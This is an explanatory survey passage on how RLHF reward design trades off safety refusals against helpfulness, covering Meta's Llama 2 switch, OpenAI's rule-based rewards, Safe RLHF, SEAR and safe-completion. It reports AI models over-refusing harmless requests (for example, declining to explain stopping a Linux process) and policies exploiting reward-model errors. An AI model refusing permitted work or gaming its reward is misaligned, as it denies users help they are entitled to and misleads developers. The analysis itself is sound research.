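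However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve reasoning without weakening safety. The argument relies on assumptions that the paper calls plausible. The formula above gives the same result in the ideal case, where the reward doesn't distinguish refusals from answers and so gives the policy no reason to change its refusal rate. The arithmetic runs by Lu and colleagues show that a small model can fall short of that ideal. The behavior of large, fully trained models is less clear.

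A behaviour rewarded on some requests can also fail to spread to others where it is penalised. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded a 20-billion-parameter model for answering harmful requests reworded in one particular style, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain words. The model soon answered most requests in the rewarded style, but hardly any more plain requests than before. The new behaviour spread somewhat to one other style of rewording. The penalty on plain requests seems to have limited the spread, but there was no run without it, so how much it contributed is unknown.

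### Losing and regaining "I don't know"

Abstentions can disappear in the same way when a reward counts only correct answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, warns that refusal rates often collapse under such rewards as models attempt far more questions.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In a second run, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a key fact, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Every question included a note that the model could reply this way. The table shows how often each model abstained on questions with no answer.

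| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | Facts, ordinary training | Facts, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Ordinary training made all four models abstain less often, on factual questions as well as maths. Adding unanswerable maths problems to the training raised abstention on both, so the increase also carried over from maths to factual questions.

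Accuracy on answerable maths problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, although the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions. Because all the answerable test questions were maths, a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to factual questions in general would score just as well in the last column. Those figures may therefore overstate how well the models distinguish questions they can answer from questions they can't.

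The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved on maths. It may have produced "I don't know" too rarely during training to earn the reward, or a model that size may be bad at detecting when a problem lacks information.

### Why some early models refused too much

Optimisation can wipe out refusals, but people have also blamed "too much RLHF" for models that refuse too often. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, for example, declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra attribute this kind of failure to a mismatch between the reward model's score and what users need. In their account, the reward model overvalues phrases such as safety warnings, and reinforcement learning exploits the error. Developers who assume that a rising score means a better assistant won't notice. Lambert and Calandra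 argue for this explanation but don't test it on refusals.

Under the threshold formula, the same optimiser can produce either fault, depending on the labels. Suppose the labels reward refusing a harmful request with b = 2 and penalise a needless refusal by only a = 0.2. The policy then gains by refusing whenever more than 9% of similar-looking requests are harmful, which could easily be true of requests containing the word "kill". If the labels reward only helpfulness, b is negative and the policy gains nothing by refusing even a plain request for a weapon. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty strengthens whichever tendency the scores reward. This is compatible with Lambert's view in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that it is inaccurate to blame the training method for needless refusals.

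In a recent experiment, a safety reward caused over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using a safety reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones. The safety of the model's final answers levelled off long before the other things it was learning from harmful prompts. Both kinds of prompt also shared one limit on how far the model could move from its starting point. The researchers attribute the worsening over-refusal to this combination.

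Anthropic's evasive assistants fit the same account, and so does the company's partial remedy, which was to use a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Adding ordinary requests lowers q, the share of harmful requests among prompts that look alike to the policy, so refusing a doubtful request is rewarded less often.

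## How do developers reward refusals that should happen?

To make a model refuse harmful requests, developers score safety separately from helpfulness and let the safety score override or outweigh the helpfulness score. Three methods are well documented. Meta switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score when a prompt or response looked risky. OpenAI added or subtracted points according to written rules. Researchers at Peking University kept raising the weight on safety while the model exceeded a limit on harm. The papers on these methods date from 2023 and 2024 and their models are obsolete, but reports from 2025 and 2026 describe similar rewards.

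All three methods make harmful answers rarer, but it is harder to do this without also teaching the model to refuse harmless requests. When OpenAI's researchers compared models by hand, a model trained on human safety labels gave no harmful responses but refused 15% of harmless requests, while a model trained with rules refused only 3% of them but gave a few harmful responses.

### Two reward models and a switch

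Helpfulness and harmlessness labels often conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model on each kind for its chat model, Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), safety annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out an unsafe response, then picked the safer of two responses. Under Meta's guidelines, responses were to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add information if possible, so annotators should usually have preferred an explained refusal to a flat one.

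Annotators also marked each response as safe or unsafe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, only the chosen response was safe; in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. As in Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of the chosen responses are harmful, but none was chosen over a refusal that annotators had marked safe.

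The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators' choices.

| Test data | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models each did better than the other on their own kind of data, but the helpfulness model was nearly as accurate as the safety model on safety comparisons. In Anthropic's earlier test, reward models trained on one kind of label did worse than chance on the other. Meta's models probably avoided this because Meta mixed some safety data into the helpfulness model's training and some helpfulness data into the safety model's.

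The low accuracies come largely from near-ties. When annotators called one response "significantly better" in a safety comparison, the safety model scored that response higher 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. For helpfulness comparisons with the same rating, the safety model did so 64.6% of the time and the helpfulness model 80.7%. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak argument for a separate safety model. A better argument is that two scores let the developer decide when each should count.

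Meta's rule for the final stage of training was

score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe response, and the threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to all other prompts. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored that low. Without the tag, nearly half of the unsafe responses in that data would have been scored for helpfulness rather than safety.

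On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count toward the reward. A refusal and a careful general answer earn the same reward if the reward model scores them as equally safe, and the refusal earns more if it scores slightly safer. Meta also rescaled the scores to a standard spread and set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.01 or 0.005. With a β that low, small differences in score can have a large effect, though Meta stopped training after 200 to 400 steps.

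In one of Meta's examples, an early version of the model wrote a scam email from a supposedly stranded traveller who needed $10,000. After safety training, it refused and explained at some length why scams are wrong. Meta also compared checkpoints trained with and without adversarial prompts. The one trained with them had higher safety scores and similar helpfulness scores. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which the policy had been trained to score well on. Meta doesn't isolate the effect of the switch itself.

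### Rules in place of labels

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that after ordinary RLHF, the model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused innocuous requests, such as where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought both faults could arise when its instructions to annotators left too much unspecified.

OpenAI used what it called rule-based reward models, which were copies of GPT-4 prompted to classify a response using a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's prompt. One rubric had four categories: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for example), disallowed content, and a safe response that didn't refuse. OpenAI could then reward the model for refusing harmful training prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

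OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The two models differed in many other ways, so this figure doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, ran a better test a year later. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* compared rules directly with human labels.

### How the human labels went wrong

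The annotators in this project knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. For each prompt they sampled four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. If the policy called for a refusal, they gave a perfect refusal a 7, a long-winded one a lower score, and disallowed content a 1. Unlike most of the published guidelines, these instructions included exact rules for scoring refusals.

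Even so, the first model trained on the labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to their instructions, which asked annotators for varied responses but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among those responses. Only a third did. The dataset had about as many harmless prompts as prompts calling for a firm refusal, so it contained roughly three highly rated refusals for every low-rated one. The reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as high as good answers.

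The safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to cause severe over-refusal. To fix the dataset, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a new model.

In another error, some annotators rating responses about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting a preference like this usually means collecting new labels.

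### Scoring a response by propositions

Mu and colleagues replaced the safety labels with propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it can't comply" and "criticises the user's request or values". A language model acting as grader reads the prompt and response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

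Whether a proposition is good or bad depends on the request. The researchers sorted requests into those that call for a firm refusal, those that call for a gentler refusal (mainly requests about self-harm), and those the model should answer. Stating an inability to comply is rewarded in the first group and penalized in the last.

The total reward adds the propositions to the score from a helpful-only reward model:

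total(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here r is the helpful-only score for response y to prompt x, each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is a weight. Some φ terms summarise several propositions, such as the probability that the response is ideal. Each group of requests had 18 to 23 terms.

The weights come from ranked examples. For a prompt that calls for a firm refusal, a language model wrote an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a response with disallowed content. The researchers then chose weights that made this loss small, averaged over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

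loss = max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. With so few weights to set, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category seem to be enough.

Before adding the rules, Mu and colleagues checked how the helpful-only reward model scored these examples. Its scores didn't separate ideal refusals from flawed ones or from disallowed content, so it neither favored nor penalized refusals of harmful requests. Its training data contained no unsafe requests, so it had no examples from which to learn either preference. The lack of a preference is still a problem, because such scores don't train the policy to refuse.

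The method relies on an accurate grader. On 518 responses the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

Grading each proposition separately may also limit AI judges' bias towards apologies. A response that apologises and then writes the scam email gets credit for the apology but still loses points for the email.

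### Rules against human labels

Mu and colleagues trained one model on helpfulness data alone, another with the repaired human safety labels added, and a third with the rules added. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model produced them. The team also ran automatic tests on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat and 198 harmless ones from XSTest.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | Responses without disallowed content, WildChat | Harmless requests not refused, XSTest |
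|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

The model trained with human labels was the safest, but it refused far more harmless requests than the other two. The model trained with the rules refused harmless requests about as often as the helpful-only model, and most of the disallowed content disappeared.

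The human evaluation probably makes the helpful-only model look safer than it was. Only 70 of the prompts called for a firm refusal, but the published margins of error imply that the first column covers well over 300 responses, most of them to harmless prompts. If nearly all the disallowed content came in response to those 70, the helpful-only model gave a harmful response to roughly 30% of them and the rule-trained model to about 13%. The helpful-only estimate is close to that model's 31% on WildChat, but the rule-trained estimate is well above the 4% measured there, so the rules may have left more harmful answers than the headline figures suggest.

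Mu and colleagues combine the safety and over-refusal percentages from the human evaluation into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. The model trained with rules scores 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and the model trained on human labels 91.7. This measure gives a harmful answer and a needless refusal about the same weight. A developer worried about instructions for weapons might reasonably prefer the human-labelled model despite its needless refusals. The difference between the rules model and the helpful-only model is about the size of the sampling error, and the WildChat results are much better evidence of an improvement.

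The automatic tests use the same propositions as the training reward, so a mistake by the grader could raise both the reward and the test result. This is less of a worry on WildChat, where two other safety classifiers gave similar results.

The comparison also doesn't show that human labels must cause over-refusal. The labels had already needed to be fixed once, and a better-balanced set might have worked well. Developers can also combine the rules with human labels. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human labels, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points in a smaller model.

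Rules are easier to revise than human comparisons. OpenAI's ideal firm refusal in this work included a short apology, but its models had almost stopped apologising by early 2026. A developer using propositions can make such a change by editing a rule and refitting the weights. With human comparisons, thousands of apologetic refusals might need new labels.

### A limit on harm

The weights Mu and colleagues fitted stay fixed during training, even if the policy turns out to be too dangerous or too cautious. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the weight on safety as the policy changes.

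In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged the same pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had not done. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. They also checked every response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it was harmless in all of them.

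The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no meaningful zero, so a developer can't use it to say how much harm is too much. Dai and colleagues solved this by adding the safe and unsafe labels to the loss:

loss = −log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · c(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · c(less harmful))

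Here c is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are each +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The added terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Training then maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. In practice, the policy earns

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where the multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts. After each training step, the multiplier changes according to

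ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · (average cost − limit)

with α controlling the speed. While the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and refusing harmful requests becomes more profitable. Once the policy is safer than the limit requires, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds with new data each time. Harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5% of the evaluation set. People also rated the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points, so the gain in safety can't have come from flat refusals alone. But the evaluation prompts came mainly from safety categories and attacks, so they don't show how often the model refused ordinary requests.

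The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and even the best values, 1 and 2, did worse than the changing multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison, and AI judges may rate safety refusals more favorably than users do.

One weakness is that the limit applies to the average across responses, so many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a limit on every response, then relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit. Later work has concentrated on the theory. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement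 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, proves that two related algorithms, neither of which fits a reward model, converge on the best policy.

### One harmful request under all three methods

Suppose a user asks for a text message to trick an elderly neighbour into revealing her bank password. The policy might write the message, refuse plainly ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"), or scold the user ("What a disgusting thing to ask. I won't do it"). All the scores here are invented.

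| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score (0 to 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2.0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Plain refusal | −1.0 | 0.95 | −3 |
| Scolding refusal | −1.5 | 0.90 | −2 |

On helpfulness alone, the answer scores 3 points higher than the plain refusal, so annotators would choose it about 95% of the time. The next table shows the reward for each response once safety also counts.

| Response | Llama 2, tagged prompt | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Rules | Safe RLHF, λ = 0.3 | Safe RLHF, λ = 0.5 |
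|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | −2.9 | −2.9 | −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Plain refusal | 2.9 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Scolding refusal | 2.2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Meta converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds, so a safety score of 0.05 becomes −2.9. The helpfulness scores in the example are already log-odds, and the table leaves out the final rescaling, which wouldn't change the order. If the prompt has a tag, all three responses get their safety scores, and the refusals easily outscore the answer. Without a tag, only the answer gets its safety score, because only that score is below 0.15. The refusals keep their poor helpfulness scores but still outscore the answer.

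Now suppose the policy words the message so innocently that its safety score is 0.20. On an untagged prompt, the answer passes the threshold, earns its full helpfulness score of 2.0 and scores higher than both refusals. A small error by the safety model has raised the answer's reward by almost 5 points.

Suppose the rules add 2 points for refusing, subtract 1 for judgmental language and subtract 3.5 for disallowed content, and the grader is certain about each. Before fitting, when every weight is zero, the pair made up of the plain refusal and the answer would have a loss of 1 + 2 − (−1) = 4. With these weights, the plain refusal scores 1.5 points higher than the scolding one, which scores 1 point higher than the answer, so the loss is zero for every pair.

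An innocent-looking message can also mislead the grader, but the reward changes gradually with the grader's estimate of the chance that the answer contains disallowed content. At 50%, the answer earns 0.25, which is still less than a plain refusal earns. At 20%, it earns 1.3, which is more than the refusal earns.

Under Safe RLHF, the result depends on how far training has gone. At λ = 0.3, the answer scores highest. If the policy writes the message 90% of the time and otherwise refuses plainly, the average cost is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.3. With the settings that Dai and colleagues used in their first round, a limit of zero and α = 0.01, the next update raises λ to 0.303. The plain refusal overtakes the answer at λ = 3/7, or about 0.43, which takes roughly 30 updates if the policy doesn't change. The scolding refusal doesn't overtake it until λ is about 0.58.

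If this were the only prompt, the policy could write the message 43% of the time and still meet the limit of zero, because the negative cost of its refusals would offset the positive cost of the messages. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in later rounds, which in this example would allow only plain refusals. Real training averages the cost over many prompts, so safe responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others.

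Only the rules explicitly penalise the scolding. The other two methods would mark it down only if annotators had done so when they compared responses.

### What developers have reported since

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method similar to Meta's switch. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. For general requests, the prompt's dataset determines which model scores the response. Because the safety labels only mark responses as safe or unsafe, they don't train the safety model to score a well-explained refusal above a flat one.

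*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both built on Llama 3. Some experimental evidence supports keeping them apart. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a study of reasoning models, found that separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts balanced safety and refusal better than a single preference reward for both.

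Other companies have also made written rubrics part of the reward. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google combines a reward model trained on human preferences with a prompted model that grades responses against set rubrics. This combination resembles OpenAI's method of adding rules to a helpful-only score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI has since moved towards rewarding the most helpful response that stays safe.

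Researchers outside these companies have made the rules easier to adjust. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows the style of Mu and colleagues but takes its safety and compliance scores from an existing safety classifier. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input each time it scores a response, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

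In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them, each with its own weight, to pick training examples for three open models. When they raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models became more helpful and also more harmful. A developer can therefore adjust the balance between helpfulness and harm by changing a weight, but this doesn't remove the trade-off. The work is independent of Anthropic and doesn't show how the company trains Claude.

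Assistants that use software tools need a further check, because a model can write a refusal and run the harmful command anyway. One baseline reward in *RUBAS* (2026), a study of agent safety, gives credit for refusing a harmful request only if the model also calls no tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI judge that is given the earlier conversation in a long chat, the underlying intent when a user disguises a request, and the unsafe action when the model is using tools.

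More context hasn't removed the risk of rewarding refusals too much. During reinforcement learning, Beam tended to get better at refusing harmful requests and worse at complying with harmless ones, and a later stage of training reversed both changes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a four-billion-parameter model rewarded only for satisfying a safety classifier became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. When the developers also penalized excessive refusals, the safety rate still rose from about 60% to over 97%.

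## How do developers keep models from refusing harmless requests?

Safety training alone tends to make models refuse too often, so developers penalize needless refusals. They add comparisons that rank an answer above a refusal, have an AI judge give refusals lower scores, or score safe responses by how useful they are, so that a flat refusal scores low even when the request is dangerous.

### How far safety training overshoots

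Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, measured over-refusal in models that read images together with text. In one of their examples, a model won't write an article condemning domestic violence because the attached picture looks disturbing. They trained three open models on safety preferences from several datasets, including their own, and found that this training could make over-refusal worse than in the original models.

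The table shows what happened to one of the three, Qwen2-VL-7B, as they increased the amount of their own data.

| Preference pairs | Harmless responses to unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.2% | 7.0% |
| 20,000 | 95.9% | 8.9% |
| 30,000 | 96.7% | 8.5% |
| 50,000 | 96.4% | 7.2% |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.9% | 6.3% |

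Over-refusal more than doubled as the training data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 pairs, then fell by more than a quarter with further data, with no loss of safety. Perhaps the model first learned a crude rule of refusing whatever looked sensitive, and needed more data to learn the exceptions. A developer who stopped at 20,000 pairs, when the safety score had nearly levelled off, would have ended up with the highest over-refusal rate in the table.

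The way Wu and colleagues chose the winning responses may explain part of the rise. Nine models responded to each request, and two reward models scored the responses, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. The response with the highest combined score became the chosen one:

combined score = λ × harmlessness + (1 − λ) × helpfulness

The weight on harmlessness, λ, is set to 0.8 or 0.9 after the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are put on a standard scale. At 0.8, an answer that scores two standard deviations higher than a refusal on helpfulness still loses if it scores more than half a standard deviation lower on harmlessness. A reward model could easily underrate an answer's harmlessness by that much when a safe request includes an unpleasant picture.

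To counter this, the dataset includes 10,115 cases in which one text appears with two images, and only one of the combinations is unsafe. A request for help with planning an event is harmless next to most pictures but not next to a picture of a riot. An extra term in the training loss compares the same response under both images:

loss = −log σ(β · [r(y, matching image) − r(y, other image)])

Here y is the chosen response for the matching image, and r is the score implied by the model's own probabilities, as in direct preference optimization. If y is a refusal that suits the riot picture, training raises its score with that picture relative to its score with the harmless one. If y is an answer that suits the harmless picture, training raises its score with the harmless picture relative to its score with the riot picture.

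Qwen2-VL-7B had a worse balance of safety and over-refusal without the paired images and this extra term. The two AI judges that measured this also helped label the training requests as safe or unsafe, so the tests may repeat some of the data's mistakes.

### What opposite kinds of pair can teach

A text-only reward model also needs both kinds of example. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. Given a conversation and two responses, it grades the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as its grades and ranking get further from the labels.

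The labels came from HelpSteer3, a synthetic blend of safety data, and a subset of Arena votes. The safety data is important because a reward model trained only on the votes would probably learn the voters' dislike of refusals, even justified ones. But if the safety data contained only harmful prompts, it would encourage the reward model to favor refusals of harmless requests too.

A balanced mix of preference data would include pairs where a safe response ranks above an unsafe one on a harmful prompt, and pairs where an answer ranks above a refusal on a harmless prompt. Developers can easily produce the refusals for the second kind from a template.

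Suppose that all the safe responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and that the reward model takes a shortcut by adding the same amount c to every refusal, whatever the prompt. If refusals win a share s of the pairs, the value of c that fits best is

c = ln(s / (1 − s))

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless pairs, c is zero and the average loss stays at 0.69, the same as guessing. The reward model can lower it only by learning which prompts are harmful. With three harmful pairs for every harmless one, c is 1.10, and the shortcut alone lowers the loss to 0.56. Mu and colleagues' first human labels, which led to severe over-refusal, had roughly that ratio.

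Even a balanced blend contains no comparisons between a flat refusal and an explained one, or between a refusal and partial compliance, so the reward model has to get those preferences from elsewhere. The blend also covers only clear cases. When a parent asks how to secretly read their daughter's messages, the reward model has to extrapolate from prompts that were obviously harmful or obviously fine.

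If a template opens every losing refusal with the same sentence, the reward model can learn to penalize that sentence instead of the act of refusing. It would then fail to penalize a needless refusal that was worded differently, and it would give a lower score to a justified refusal that happened to use the sentence. Varying the templates should help.

In an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, such pairs don't determine the size of the penalty either. When the same kind of response is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, so the gap depends on when training stops. NVIDIA's labels include a grade for each response, which sets the size of the gap.

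Later choices can change what a refusal earns. When NVIDIA used its reward model to train the assistant, long reasoning became a problem, so it added an adjustment for length:

reward = average grade + 0.5 × shortness of reasoning + 0.5 × shortness of answer

NVIDIA scores the shortness of each of 16 responses to the same prompt from 0 for the longest to 1 for the shortest, then subtracts the group's average. A flat refusal with little reasoning behind it would usually have both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer, and could gain a full point relative to the longest response. This wouldn't be enough for a refusal graded 1 to outscore an answer graded 4, but it could decide a closer case. NVIDIA gives a further bonus for brevity only to responses with grades near the top of the group, which a needless refusal should seldom reach.

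### Penalising refusals while rewarding harmful thoughts

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses an explicit penalty for refusing and describes SEAR-1.5B, a small model that reasons before it answers. Its developers argue that over-refusal persists partly because a model's reasoning often just confirms a decision it has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning usually stayed harmless. When it turned harmful, the answer tended to become harmful as well. They wanted a model that could consider a dangerous interpretation of a request and still give a suitable answer.

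Half of SEAR's training prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Most of the harmless ones are ordinary instructions, but a tenth come from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. On harmless prompts, GPT-5-mini judges how severely the response refuses, and this judgement counts for half the reward, alongside Skywork's helpfulness score.

| Grade | What the response does |
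|---|---|
| 1 | Answers directly |
| 2 | Hedges or leaves out details, or declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative |
| 3 | Clearly declines, with little explanation and no real substitute |
| 4 | Declines firmly and cites policy or safety |
| 5 | Declines more than the user asked for, lectures the user or ends the conversation |

If several descriptions fit, the judge picks the most severe. The paper includes this scale and a simpler yes/no question about whether the response refuses. It doesn't give the formula that turns the judge's verdict into a reward, so it's unclear exactly how much a refusal lowers the reward.

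The order of the grades is debatable too. A curt refusal gets a 3, while one that cites a safety policy as its reason can get a 4, which is worse. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred refusals that gave a reason. Both kinds of refusal are failures when the request is harmless, but a reward based on these grades could teach the model to give fewer reasons when it does refuse.

On harmful prompts, the model earns two rewards that pull against each other. OpenAI's moderation tool scores a text from 0 to 1 in each category of harm, and M is the highest of those scores:

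reward for the reasoning = the smaller of M(reasoning) and 0.3

reward for the answer = 1 − M(answer)

Training rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for keeping them out of its answer. In one example, the prompt contains instructions for blackmailing someone with explicit images. The model begins to plan the blackmail in its reasoning, then notes that this is illegal. In its answer, it declines and suggests where a victim could find help.

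The developers needed three attempts to make this work. Each attempt used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and started from a model that had already learned by imitation to reason about safety.

1. They added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.
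2. They stopped learning from responses whose answers were already as safe as possible. The reasoning then became *less* harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to go together and the model was now mainly learning to give safe answers.
3. They applied the first reward only to the words of the reasoning and the second only to the words of the answer. The reasoning explored harmful ideas without running out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

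The developers averaged the weights of four training runs to produce the final model. They did the same for two comparison models, which used the same data and starting point.

| Model | Combined safety and compliance | Safe answers after attack, ClearHarm | Safe answers after attack, Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
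| Reward for the answer only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |

The last two columns are average safety scores from an attack that replaces the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. SEAR resisted the attack best, as expected of a model trained to recover from harmful reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which is about twenty times larger, scored 0.752 and 0.659.

The first column combines the share of attacks that a model resists with the share of harmless requests it answers. SEAR also scored higher here than TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model several times its size, which got 0.909. But the formula is an odd choice for a study of over-refusal:

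combined score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

A model can do badly on one measure and still get a fairly high score on this quadratic mean. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that managed 70% on both measures. A score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both, or that the model resisted every attack but answered only 85% of harmless requests. The paper also plots the two rates separately, which is the better way to compare the models.

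A larger gap in the evidence is that the results don't show how much over-refusal the explicit penalty prevented. GPT-5-mini marked down refusals of harmless prompts for all three models in the table, so the differences between them come from how the developers rewarded responses to harmful prompts. Those differences support rewarding harmful exploration in the reasoning, at least in a model this small, but measuring the penalty's effect would require another run without GPT-5-mini's score.

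The method also leaves harmful plans in the reasoning. That matters little if only the developer sees the reasoning, but it would defeat the purpose if users could read it.

### Scoring the answer instead of the decision

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* argues that training a model to choose between refusing and complying makes it too sensitive to how a request sounds. OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion, doesn't reward the model for making that choice correctly. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the blunter one. GPT-5, trained with safe-completion, withheld the details even when the request read like an engineering problem, but it explained why and offered to draft a list of specifications to request from a supplier.

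For each safety-related prompt in reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where s runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance with it, and h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal or useful alternatives. Here is how the formula might treat an ambiguous request like the first one, with invented scores:

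| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General safety guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

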